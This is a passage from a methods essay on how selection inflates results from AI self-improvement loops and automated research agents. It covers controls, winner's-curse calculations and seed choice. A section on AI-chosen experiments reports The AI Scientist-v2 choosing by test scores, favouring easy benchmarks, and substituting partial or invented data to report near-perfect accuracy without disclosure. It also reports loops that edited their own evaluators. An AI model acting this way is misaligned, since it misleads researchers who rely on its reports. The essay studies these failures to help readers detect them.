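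Papers on rival systems are another place to look for reruns, because researchers will publish a competitor's bad result. The Mendel Gödel Machine paper reports a baseline run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine in which the evolved agent lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark. Such results also need some caution, because rivals have little reason to tune a baseline carefully.

#### Controls and transfer tests

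In one control for the Darwin Gödel Machine, the starting agent wrote every change, so the agent doing the rewriting never improved. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot. It gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench and 14 on the Polyglot selection set, compared with 30 and 24 for the full loop. More than half of the measured gain therefore did not require a better rewriting agent.

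Only the rest of the gain supports the claim of self-improvement, and the evidence for it is weaker. On Polyglot the full loop beat this control by five tasks out of 50. Since the three full-loop runs differed by only two tasks, the advantage may well be real, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the control varies from run to run. The control also had fewer chances to produce a high score by luck. On SWE-bench it produced 26 agents that could still edit code, compared with 41 for the full loop, and it cost about $10,000, less than half what the full loop cost.

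Another control dropped the archive and always built on the latest working agent. It reached 23.0% on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot. A third control always built on the highest-scoring agent. It reached 39.7% on SWE-bench and 30.0% on Polyglot, close to the scores of the control without self-improvement. These results suggest that the archive matters, though the same reservation about single runs applies.

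The transfer tests are the best evidence that the loop found something generally useful. The agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score and almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. The loop used no Polyglot tasks to select the SWE-bench agent, so this score is fully held out. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, a modest gain over the starting agent's 20.0%.

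The researchers also swapped the language model inside the agents. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks and the final agent 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The loop had used the same 200 tasks for selection, so these scores don't show how the agents perform on new problems.

With two Claude models swapped in, the gains on Polyglot were 1.3 and 1.2 points, or about three tasks out of 225 each. Zhang and colleagues cite these gains as evidence that the improvements generalize across models. Differences that small could easily be noise, and the improvements may have had little left to add to a stronger model.

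#### What remains uncounted

Zhang and colleagues set the 40% threshold based on the noise they had seen in "preliminary runs". They don't say how many runs there were, whether the runs were complete or how well they performed.

One of the prompts used in the Polyglot experiments may contain a trace of earlier attempts. It included a warning against using the settings minItems and maxItems when defining a tool. An agent in the SWE-bench run had written these same settings into its editing tool. Someone had probably seen them cause errors and added the warning.

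People seem to have adjusted the loop between runs in response to what happened. This is ordinary debugging, and it doesn't suggest that anyone hid a bad result. But a reader who wants to know how well such a loop works on the first try on a new benchmark also needs to know about the earlier attempts.

### When an AI system makes the choices

In some automated research systems, a language model decides which experiments to develop further and report. Because the model chooses in place of a person and doesn't follow a precise rule, its choices don't fit neatly under researcher selection or loop selection, but they can bias a result in the same way.

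In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested how two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, choose among experiments. They invented a task of classifying sequences of coloured shapes so that the language models could not have seen it in training. From each of 20 research projects per system, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The validation score is used for selection, and the test score is meant to be held out.

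The researchers then made a second version of each group of five, reversing only the test scores. The experiment with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that chose properly would be unaffected. Each system chose ten times from each version of each group, for 200 trials per condition.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
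|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

In nearly half of the trials with reversed test scores, The AI Scientist-v2 picked the experiment that was worst on training and validation. It never did so with the original scores. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. A high test score may stand out more in The AI Scientist-v2 because it compares the whole group of experiments at once, while Agent Laboratory scores them one at a time.

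The 200 trials come from 20 projects, so they are not 200 independent observations, but this can't explain a change as large as 0% to 49%. The experiment doesn't show how much choosing by test score inflates real results. When validation and test scores agree, as they usually do, choosing by either leads to much the same experiment. The inflation is greatest when a system compares many experiments of similar quality, because the one with the best test score may well be the luckiest.

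#### Arbitrary choices and favourable ones

The same researchers also tested how the systems choose benchmarks. They listed 20 benchmarks in random order and asked each system to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. This is poor research practice, but it doesn't favour good results, because the order was unrelated to difficulty.

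The AI Scientist-v2, by contrast, made 47% of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best existing score on each benchmark. Without those scores the figure was 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance. This kind of choice is more worrying because it depends on how good the results are likely to look.

Some choices are missing from the finished paper. In another test, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so an honest method could get only about 80% or 70% right. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the data supplied or made up its own, and it reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of those runs. The papers it wrote sometimes didn't mention the switch, so someone counting experiments from such a paper would find only one excellent result.

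Loops can also change the test openly. Chen and colleagues found 14 studies in which the system modified its own evaluator, scoring guide or tests, and eight of these reported no fixed outside reference to keep the scores comparable. Counting the candidates isn't enough in such a loop, since a score may be higher in round ten than in round one because the test got easier.

#### Whether an auditor can find the selection

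Luo and colleagues had a language model check 200 projects for selective reporting. Half of them had the problem, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 53.5% of the time when given only the paper and 70% when also given the logs and code. It did better on the other three problems they tested, including leaks of test data into training, where full records raised accuracy from 45.5% to 80%.

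An accuracy of 70% is too low for the auditor to judge papers by itself. If one paper in five had the problem, about six in ten of its warnings would be false alarms, even with full records. The auditor could still help a human reader decide which logs to open first.

The published prompt for selective reporting ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, which looks like a copying error. If the auditor received that wording, it had to answer a different question from the one described in the rest of the prompt, and its result might improve with a corrected prompt.

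All these findings concern two systems working on one artificial task. Luo and colleagues also used older models, with o3-mini writing code for The AI Scientist-v2 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor. Current models may choose and audit better, but the design fault doesn't depend on the model. Both systems showed test scores to the component that decides which experiments to pursue or report. Developers can prevent the problem by hiding those scores until the decision is final.

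### Questions for a paper and its logs

The order below puts first the questions that can save the most work.

1. **Can anyone check the result exactly?** If the claim is only that a valid proof or construction exists, check the object. The number of tries doesn't affect it.
2. **How many complete runs did the researchers start?** Include pilots, crashed runs and abandoned ones. Search the paper for "preliminary", look for run numbers in the released files and compare the total spending with the cost of one run.
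3. **Which run produced the headline, and how did the others do?** If the paper gives only a mean and standard deviation for a few runs on a small test, try to work out the individual scores.
4. **How many versions did each run score, and who picked the final one?** Separate choices made by the loop's stated rule from choices made by people.
5. **Did any task in the headline test help to choose a version or give the loop feedback?** If so, look for a score on other tasks, and check that the researchers tested the starting version on them too.
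6. **Did the controls get equal chances?** Compare the number of runs, the number of working candidates and the cost.
7. **What did the researchers leave out, and when did they decide to?** Look for missing tasks, metrics and benchmarks. Where results for each task are available, put the missing ones back and recalculate the gain.
8. **If an AI system ran the experiments, what could it see when it chose?** Find the point in the logs where it first received test scores. Then compare the number of experiments in the logs with the number in the paper, and check that they used the data supplied.
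9. **Has anyone else run the loop?** Look for independent replications and for papers that use it as a baseline, and ask the researchers about versions that didn't work.

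## Calculating what the best of many tries gains by chance

After counting the tries behind a result, a reader can calculate how good the best one would look if all of them were equally good. This depends on the number of tries and the noise in a single score.

### The best of N equal candidates

Suppose N candidates have the same true accuracy, and each gets a score equal to that accuracy plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The top scorer's noise is the largest of N draws, which gives the winner's curse a definite average size:

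average inflation of the best score = σ × m(N)

Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

For two candidates the value is easy to find. Two standard normal draws lie 1.13 apart on average, and their midpoint averages zero, so the higher one averages half of 1.13, or 0.56. With more candidates, the best draw equals z when one of the N lands on z and the other N − 1 fall below it. Averaging over every possible z gives

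m(N) = ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z.

On a test of n pass-or-fail items, the score of an agent with true accuracy p has standard deviation σ = √(p(1 − p)/n). With 60 items and a true accuracy of 50%, σ is 6.5 percentage points. Sixty items is a realistic test size, since the Darwin Gödel Machine used 60 tasks for its first two stages of testing.

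| Equal candidates, N | Expected maximum, m(N) | Inflation on 60 items | Inflation on 240 items | Inflation on 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 points | 1.8 points | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.6 points | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 11.4 points | 5.7 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 16.2 points | 8.1 points | 4.0 points |
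| 1,000 | 3.24 | 20.9 points | 10.5 points | 5.1 points |

The best of 100 equally good agents therefore scores about 66% on the 60 items, 16 points above its true accuracy.

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, because very high draws from a bell curve are rare. Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds almost one σ, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than three quarters of one. Most of the inflation comes from the first few candidates. Even with two equally good agents, the higher of their scores on 60 items is 3.6 points too high on average.

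Inflation is also proportional to σ, which halves when the test has four times as many items. A developer who wants to halve the inflation of the best of 100 agents can test them on 240 items instead of 60, or try only six agents.

Papers often replace m(N) with √(2 ln N), which is easier to calculate but always too high. Hu and Tang point out that for four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03. Even for 100 candidates it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51, so a reader who uses it will attribute too much of the gain to chance.

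The formula also assumes that every score is equally noisy. If a loop tests some agents on 10 items and others on 200, the highest score will probably belong to an agent with the shorter test, even when all the agents are equally good. The formula also overstates the inflation for scores near 100%, because luck can raise them only slightly.

### When scores rise and fall together

Candidates in a loop usually face the same test items, which reduces the winner's curse. Suppose 100 agents all pass the same 20 of the 60 items, all fail another 20, and each have an even chance on each of the remaining 20. Every agent's expected accuracy is still 50%, but their scores can now differ by luck on only 20 items. The standard deviation of their scores drops from 6.5 points to 3.7, and the best agent's inflation drops from 16 points to about 9.

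The developers may have been lucky or unlucky in how many easy items they drew. That luck moves every agent's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which agent wins, and over many possible tests it averages zero. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of ρ, the average inflation is

σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(N)

In the example ρ is two thirds. A correlation of 0.9 would leave about 5 points of inflation.

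Comparing candidates with an incumbent adds another error that all the candidates share. If the incumbent's score is too low by luck, every candidate's measured gain is too high. In Hu and Tang's loops, only 44 to 60% of the noise variance in a measured gain was specific to the individual candidate. Luck therefore put the winner ahead of the other candidates by only about 66 to 77% as much as it would have if the errors had been independent.

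The best of many tries gains less by chance when the candidates are similar. If 100 candidate pages of instructions are ten pages with trivial changes of wording, and the agent answers the same way each time, there are only about ten separate draws. But if the agent's answers vary between attempts, even exact copies count as separate draws, so a developer could score one unchanged agent 100 times and report the best result.

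### How much of the winner's lead is real

The calculation so far assumes that all candidates are equally good, which is the worst case. Usually some really are better. Let the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of s, and let e be the standard deviation of the noise in each score. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), so the winner's measured lead over the average candidate is

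√(s² + e²) × m(N)

Only part of this lead will remain on new items. True differences account for a share s²/(s² + e²) of the variance in the scores. If the distributions are normal, the same share of any candidate's measured lead is real on average.

If 16 candidates have s = 1 point and e = 2 points, their measured scores have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24 points, and the winner leads the average candidate by 2.24 × 1.77, or about 4.0 points. Only 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth, of that lead is real, so the winner is about 0.8 points better than average and the other 3.2 points are luck.

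Selection still helped. A candidate chosen at random would have had no lead on average, and a perfect test would have found one 1.8 points better. The candidate chosen using the noisy test had a little under half of that improvement, and its measured lead was five times its real lead.

The developer could test more candidates or use more test items. With 100 candidates on the same test, the winner's measured lead rises to 5.6 points and its real lead to 1.1. Keeping 16 candidates but using four times as many items lowers e to 1 point, which gives a measured lead of 2.5 points and a real lead of about 1.25. With the longer test, the developer gets a slightly better candidate and a much more accurate estimate of the gain, using about two thirds as many item scores as testing 100 candidates would take.

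Extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Animal breeders use the same calculation because the offspring of the best animals keep only the heritable part of their parents' advantage. In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described the winner's curse in decision-making, which they called the *optimizer's curse*. Hu and Tang applied these results to self-improvement loops and found that 1 to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real on selection sets of 16 items.

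The winner's gain over the incumbent depends on both its lead over the average candidate and how that average compares with the incumbent. Suppose the average candidate in the example is 2 points worse than the incumbent, because most random changes to a working page of instructions make it worse. The winner then appears to beat the incumbent by about 2 points but is really 1.2 points worse. A loop that keeps the top scorer would usually replace the incumbent with a worse version and record an improvement.

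### Why accepted changes look better than they are

A loop's log of accepted changes contains only those that beat the incumbent on the selection set. This filter inflates the recorded gains even if each round tests only one candidate. Suppose a change lowers true performance by 4 points, and the noise in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 4 points. The change passes only if noise raises its measured gain by more than 4 points, which happens 16% of the time. When it passes, its measured gain averages 2.1 points, so the log overstates its effect by an average of 6.1 points, or 1.53 times the standard deviation of the noise. Hu and Tang give this factor for any change whose harm equals that standard deviation.

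Good changes rarely need luck to pass, so their measured gains are inflated less than those of harmful changes, which pass only by luck. A change that really adds 4 points passes 84% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is on average about 1.2 points too high.

The overall error therefore depends on how many of the proposed changes are harmful. Suppose a loop tests 100 changes one at a time, of which 10 raise the score by 4 points and 90 lower it by 4. It accepts about eight of the good changes and fourteen of the harmful ones, so 63% of the accepted changes make the system worse. The accepted changes have an average measured gain of 3.2 points, but their average true effect is a loss of 1 point. With 90 good changes and 10 harmful ones, about 2% of the accepted changes would be harmful.

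The unfavourable proportions are realistic. After the first round of Hu and Tang's loops, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites improved on their incumbent.

### False successes among many comparisons

Many papers report whether a difference is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, a comparison between two equally good systems gives a false success 5% of the time. The chance that 20 such independent comparisons all avoid a false success is 0.95^20, or 36%, so at least one occurs 64% of the time.

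| Independent comparisons with no real difference | Chance of at least one false success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

The measured effect of the best of 20 useless changes is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above zero, and a one-sided test at the 5% level requires only 1.64. A developer who tries 20 useless changes and tests only the best one, as if it were the only one tried, should therefore expect to find a significant improvement.

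Comparisons that share a baseline are less likely to produce at least one false success but more likely to produce several together. Suppose a developer scores the baseline once and compares 20 equally good versions with that score. If every score has the same amount of independent noise, the chance of at least one false success in one-sided tests falls to about 34%. The average number of false successes is still one, so when any occur, there are about three on average. Three versions that all beat the baseline may therefore be weaker evidence than they appear, because a single unlucky baseline score could explain all three results.

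These percentages don't show how likely a particular published success is to be false, which also depends on how many of the changes work and how reliably the test detects them. Suppose 20 of 100 tested changes work and the test detects 80% of those. The test will find 16 true successes and, among the other 80 changes, four false ones. If only two of the 100 work, it will find about 1.6 true successes and five false ones.

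### Selection measured in bits

Picking one run out of several is optimization, and one way to measure it is by the information in the choice. Naming one of N runs takes log₂ N bits, so picking the best of 16 supplies at most 4 bits and picking the best of 100 at most about 6.6.

In each round, the invoice loop selects one of five options (four candidates and the incumbent), which is at most 2.3 bits of selection, or 46 bits over twenty rounds. The developers then pick one of fifteen runs, which adds at most 3.9 bits. By this measure the loop does most of the selecting, but the developers' choice can still account for much of the published gain. In the earlier example, picking the best of five runs took at most 2.3 bits and accounted for 3 of the 8 points gained on the held-out set.

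The number of options also limits what researcher selection can achieve. If a single run has probability p of producing some result, the chance that at least one of N runs produces it is at most N × p. Choosing among fifteen runs can make a one-in-fifteen result likely, but can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million result only to about fifteen in a million. If a loop produces something that rare and the researchers really chose from only fifteen runs, their selection can't be the main explanation.

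The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a related measure of how far selection changes the distribution of outputs. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model produces N outputs and a scorer keeps the highest-scoring one. The divergence is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability with selection to its probability without it.

To calculate it, rank every possible output by score, with u as the share of outputs that score lower. The best of N has rank u when the other N − 1 outputs rank below it, so selection makes that output N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The logarithm of this ratio is ln N + (N − 1) ln u. Since ln u averages −1/N for the best of N, the divergence is

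ln N − (N − 1)/N

The result is in *nats*, units based on natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The best of 4 gives 0.64 nats, the best of 16 gives 1.84, and the best of 100 gives 3.62. These figures are upper limits on the divergence for the outputs themselves. Ties and noise in the scores reduce it because selection then depends partly on something other than the output.

Neither limit depends on whether the score measures anything useful. Picking the best of 100 identical agents supplies almost as many bits as picking the best of FunSearch's 140 cap set runs, which supplies at most 7.1, even though the chosen agent is no better than the rest and the chosen cap set really is larger. Bits measure how much choice someone had. To find out how much that choice improved the system, a reader also needs to know how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates really differ.

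### How well the theory fits 2,047 datasets

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested the effect of choosing among seeds on a large collection of ordinary classification problems. Each dataset is a table whose rows belong to one of two classes, and the median dataset has 1,901 rows. The score is AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

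One experiment tested two learning methods, random forests and logistic regression, on 1,965 of these datasets. A random forest combines many decision trees built with random choices, so its score depends on the seed. Logistic regression gives the same result for every seed. Roth compared the best AUC among K seeds with the average AUC of those seeds. The second column below shows the expected maximum multiplied by a single value of σ, 0.0105, chosen to fit the results.

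| Seeds tried | σ × m(K), with σ = 0.0105 | Measured, random forest | Measured, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.000 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.000 |

With one adjustable number, the formula matches all five random forest results to three decimal places. It also correctly gives zero inflation for logistic regression, where σ is zero and extra seeds can't help. Roth had recorded two predictions in advance, that random forest inflation would grow with the logarithm of the number of seeds and that logistic regression would show none.

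Roth's equation for the random forest results is 0.00455 × ln K + 0.00552. It fits as well as the expected maximum between 5 and 100 seeds, where m(K) rises almost linearly with ln K. Beyond that range, m(K) gradually flattens and Roth's equation gives higher values. For 1,000 seeds it gives 0.037, while the expected maximum is 0.034.

The gain varies widely around this average from dataset to dataset. In another of Roth's experiments, a random forest's AUC had a median standard deviation of only 0.0027 across seeds. If the same spread applied here, the best of ten seeds would gain about 0.004 on the median dataset, and a minority of noisy datasets would be raising the average to 0.016.

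#### Two figures for the best of ten seeds

Roth also reports a much larger gain of 0.045 from the best of ten seeds in a separate experiment on all 2,047 datasets. The 82 extra datasets can't explain the difference. To raise the average gain from 0.016 to 0.045, the best seed would have to beat the average seed by about 0.74 AUC on each of them, which is hardly possible when guessing already scores 0.5.

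The two experiments must therefore have measured different things. A gain of 0.045 requires a σ of about 0.029, nearly three times the random forest value. A less stable learner, such as a single decision tree, might vary that much, and so might a procedure in which the seed also changed how the rows were divided for testing. Roth doesn't name the learner in this experiment or explain the gap. The gain was nearly the same in two halves of the collection, 0.046 and 0.044, but that agreement doesn't show what the procedure measured.

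The figure to use for random forests is 0.016. Roth's companion paper, *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), has an earlier random forest curve that gives about 0.011 for ten seeds on 1,363 datasets, much closer to 0.016 than to 0.045. Combining 0.045 with the growth curve would also be a mistake. Roth's web summary of the study, *Which leakage types actually matter?* (2026), gives the gain from 100 seeds as 0.08, about three times the 0.026 found in the random forest experiment.

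#### Whether the effect disappears at 5,000 rows

Larger datasets should make scores less noisy. Roth tested this by taking samples of different sizes from the same datasets and measuring the gain from picking the best of ten seeds.

| Rows | Datasets | Gain from the best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 239 | 0.137 |
| 200 | 239 | 0.084 |
| 500 | 239 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 239 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 | 239 | 0.059 |
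| 5,000 | 152 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 152 | 0.005 |

Roth concludes that seed inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows. It is small in the last two lines of the table, but it doesn't shrink at the rate the theory predicts. If σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, the gain should halve between 500 and 2,000 rows, but it barely changed. It should then fall by about a third between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, but it fell by almost 90%.

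The sudden drop comes where the group of datasets changes. The first five lines use 239 datasets with at least 2,000 rows, and the last two use 152 datasets with at least 10,000. Those larger datasets may be easier or more stable. Reporting their results at 2,000 rows separately would show how much of the drop comes from having more rows. Without those results, 5,000 rows is not a safe threshold for ignoring the choice of seed.

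#### Real differences between methods

Seeds are a convenient test of the theory because Roth can assume they all produce equally good models, though Roth acknowledges not having checked this. If some of the forests really are slightly better than others, part of the 0.016 is a real gain.

When the choice is among different methods, some of the gain should be real. Roth compared the best of k configurations on the test set with one picked at random, drawing from a pool of 19 configurations of random forests, logistic regression and decision trees. The measured advantage was 0.040 when k was 10 and 0.044 when k was 19.

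With only one configuration to choose from, the advantage should be zero, but it was −0.021. Roth suggests that this is noise, but the average over 2,047 datasets is about 25 standard errors from zero. The two sides of the comparison probably measure performance differently. The increase in the advantage as k grows, which was 0.061 from one configuration to ten, is more trustworthy than its level.

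A similar problem affects an experiment in which Roth picked the best of several algorithms. The advantage was 0.013 whether there were one, five or eleven candidates. Roth attributes this to the algorithms making such similar errors that extra candidates add almost no new chances to be lucky. That may be right, but selection can't have caused the advantage, because it was just as large with only one algorithm to choose from.

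The results for very large samples are easier to interpret because they contain very little noise. On 94 datasets with samples of 100,000 rows, picking the best of ten seeds gained only 0.003, while choosing among different methods still gained 0.035. Most of that 0.035 therefore came from some methods suiting the data better than others. In the formula, more rows reduce e but do not change s, so the real share of the winner's lead approaches 100%.

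## Choosing among seeds, checkpoints and hyperparameters

How much choosing the best score inflates a result by chance depends on the noise in each score. This noise has two sources. *Training-run noise* is the variation between models from runs that differ only in their seeds. *Evaluation noise* is the variation between scores from repeated tests of the same finished model. Averaging over more runs reduces both, but averaging over more tests of one model reduces only the evaluation noise.

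### Measuring the two kinds of noise

Researchers can measure evaluation noise by re-scoring. They test one saved model several times, with different random choices during the test, and calculate the standard deviation of its scores. For training-run noise they have to repeat the whole run with new seeds. The scores of the repeated runs contain both kinds of noise, and since the variances of independent errors add up,

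variance between runs = training-run variance + evaluation variance / number of evaluations per run

Subtracting the evaluation part leaves the training part.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated evaluation noise from training variation for small agents that learn to find a red ball in a grid world, XLand-MiniGrid. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents with and without memory from the same 30 seeds, then scored every finished agent three more times. Across seeds, the memory agents' success rates on 64 test maps had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Evaluation noise made up 16% of that variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for evaluation and 8.0 for training. Testing each agent three times would reduce the total standard deviation only from 8.7 to 8.2 points, so training more agents is the better way to make the comparison more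 precise.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, discovered late in their project how much scores varied between training runs. They were training language models to reason in Greek, and accuracy wouldn't improve. They spent weeks treating this as a data problem and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

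The models always chose the most probable next word, so Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute the whole spread to training. Re-scoring one of the three models would have tested this, since Xu and colleagues found that the way a server batches requests can also change answers. Three runs are also too few to measure the noise well. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. A 6.9-point gap between training recipes was still distinguishable from the noise because it was based on 15 separately trained models.

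Repeating a training run while varying only some of its sources of randomness can understate the noise. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) describes seven extra training runs of a small language model. The initial weights affected the result considerably, while randomness later in training had little effect. Someone who changed the order of the data but kept the same initial weights would have concluded that this model was very stable.

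Evaluation noise tends to be large for agents, which take many steps per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study of 60,000 attempts at coding tasks, found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even when the model always output its most probable next word. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and small early differences led to different solutions.

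### Seeds

A person usually selects the lucky seed behind a published result, but a self-improvement loop can also select one if it can change the seed.

In autoresearch, a program Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short training job and keeps the edit if the model's validation loss goes down. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that the last improvement on the project's published chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137.

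The model trained from seed 137 had a lower loss, but the training method was no better. Keeping a seed can also slow a loop's later progress. The next edit is compared with a score that includes the luck of seed 137, and that luck usually doesn't carry over, because changing the code changes the course of training even from the same seed. A good edit can therefore look like a failure. Seed 137 reportedly didn't help when it was tried in a later session of the same kind of loop.

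#### What autoresearch found besides a seed

Selection involves much more than the choice of seed. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. According to the course page *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, the changes came from a model of depth 12 and carried over to one of depth 24, cutting its time to reach the level of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

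That transfer is good evidence of a real gain. A lucky seed can't carry over to a model twice as deep, because the same seed gives the larger model different initial weights. But the test covered the 20 changes together, so it doesn't show that each of them helped.

Some of the 20 kept changes may well have been luck. Suppose a loop tries 700 changes that have no effect, scores vary by chance, and the loop keeps any change that beats the best score so far. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of being the best of three, and so on. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 is about 6.1, so the loop would keep about six useless changes on average. In a real loop, many edits do harm, which lowers this number. Each real improvement raises it, because later changes then have to beat a new score that is less likely to be a lucky one. An 11% speedup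 would be consistent with 15 useful changes and five useless ones.

When a loop re-runs the incumbent for each comparison, a new change doesn't have to beat an old lucky score, but the loop accepts useless changes more often. With one run on each side and no required margin, a change that does nothing wins half the time. Zanolini and Le (2026) tried this on their own training runs in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a study of how to pay people in open contests. The check accepted a renamed variable as an improvement 8 times out of 20.

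Agents also misread noise when they judge results for themselves. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 experiments from eight sessions of the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Of the results that agents read as improvements, only 16% truly beat the session's best so far, but agents built on 91% in later experiments. Some of these readings may have been defensible, since a result can improve on the version the agent had just run without beating the session's best. Only 1% of the results that agents read as no improvement were real improvements.

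Developers can build a check for seed variation into the loop. The research agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures how much the score varies from seed to seed, then counts a change as an improvement only if the gain exceeds this variation by a set margin.

#### How many seeds a coding agent needs

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) trained coding agents and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, with three seeds for each of 78 experimental conditions. The standard deviations across seeds ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2, or six tasks out of 500. Improvements in this field are typically 1 to 3 points, so many are hard to tell from noise.

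The figure of 1.2 may leave out training-run noise. Shen and colleagues also tested models that other developers had trained, including Devstral-Small-2 and GLM-4.5-Air. Each of these varied by 1.3 points, entirely from evaluation noise. Since evaluation alone can produce this much variation, someone who also retrains the agent for each seed should expect a larger spread.

The second column below gives Shen and colleagues' guide to how many seeds a comparison needs, which is meant to keep the noise to at most half the true difference. The other columns are recalculated for two methods whose scores each have a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

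| True difference | Seeds, according to the guide | Seeds per method for the difference to equal two standard errors | Seeds per method for an 80% chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | About 15 | 12 | 23 |
| 2 points | About 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 points | About 2 | 2 | 3 |

The guide is reasonable, but the formula printed with it gives only 6 seeds for a difference of 1 point, because it leaves out the noise of one of the two methods. The last column is safer to plan with, because when the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the measured difference falls short of significance about half the time.

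Comparing methods with a single run each is often less reliable than it sounds. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, a larger model beat a smaller one by 7.1 standard errors over many runs. With one run of each, the smaller model would come out ahead 28% of the time. In one of Shen and colleagues' experiments on shortening training examples, one setting scored best with two seeds but 2.2 points below another setting with the third.

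#### Detecting a chosen seed

The best check is to run the published code with a few new seeds. If the headline score lies well above all of them, someone probably selected it. Without the code, a reader can compare the number of seeds behind the new method with the number behind the baseline. An unusual seed such as 137 is a weak hint that someone tried several seeds, since most people who don't care about the seed leave it at 0 or 42.

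A single published seed can also be an unlucky one. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), which presents a language model design, reported results from seed 42 and later trained four more models with different initial weights. Seed 42 was the worst of the five, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.90, compared with an average of 13.85. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which presents a method for training research agents, averages results across seeds instead. It trained models of two sizes from three seeds, tested every model with three evaluation seeds, and found mean gains of 4.4% and 4.0%.

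### Checkpoints

The winner's curse also applies to the highest point of a training curve. Suppose a model has stopped improving and its developers score 20 more checkpoints, each with independent noise of 1.2 points. The best score will average 2.2 points above the model's true performance. This gap grows with the number of checkpoints scored, even if the training is the same.

Reporting the peak score can also hide a decline. Suppose the invoice agent's true accuracy rises from 61% to 66% by round eight, then falls to 60% by round twenty because later rewrites remove useful instructions. The luckiest checkpoint scores 68%. A paper could truthfully report that the loop "reaches 68%", but that is 2 points above the checkpoint's true accuracy and 8 points above that of the agent the loop finally returns. The decline may be the most important finding about a self-improvement loop, because people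 want to know whether the gains continue.

*Break Step* (2026) shows why the whole curve is worth publishing. It reports measurements at every generation for language models trained repeatedly on text from the previous generation, including one series with StableLM-3B.

| Generation | Variety of the text (u4) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 | 119 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 179 |
| 2 | 0.891 | 275 |
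| 3 | 0.783 | 464 |
| 4 | 0.697 | 576 |

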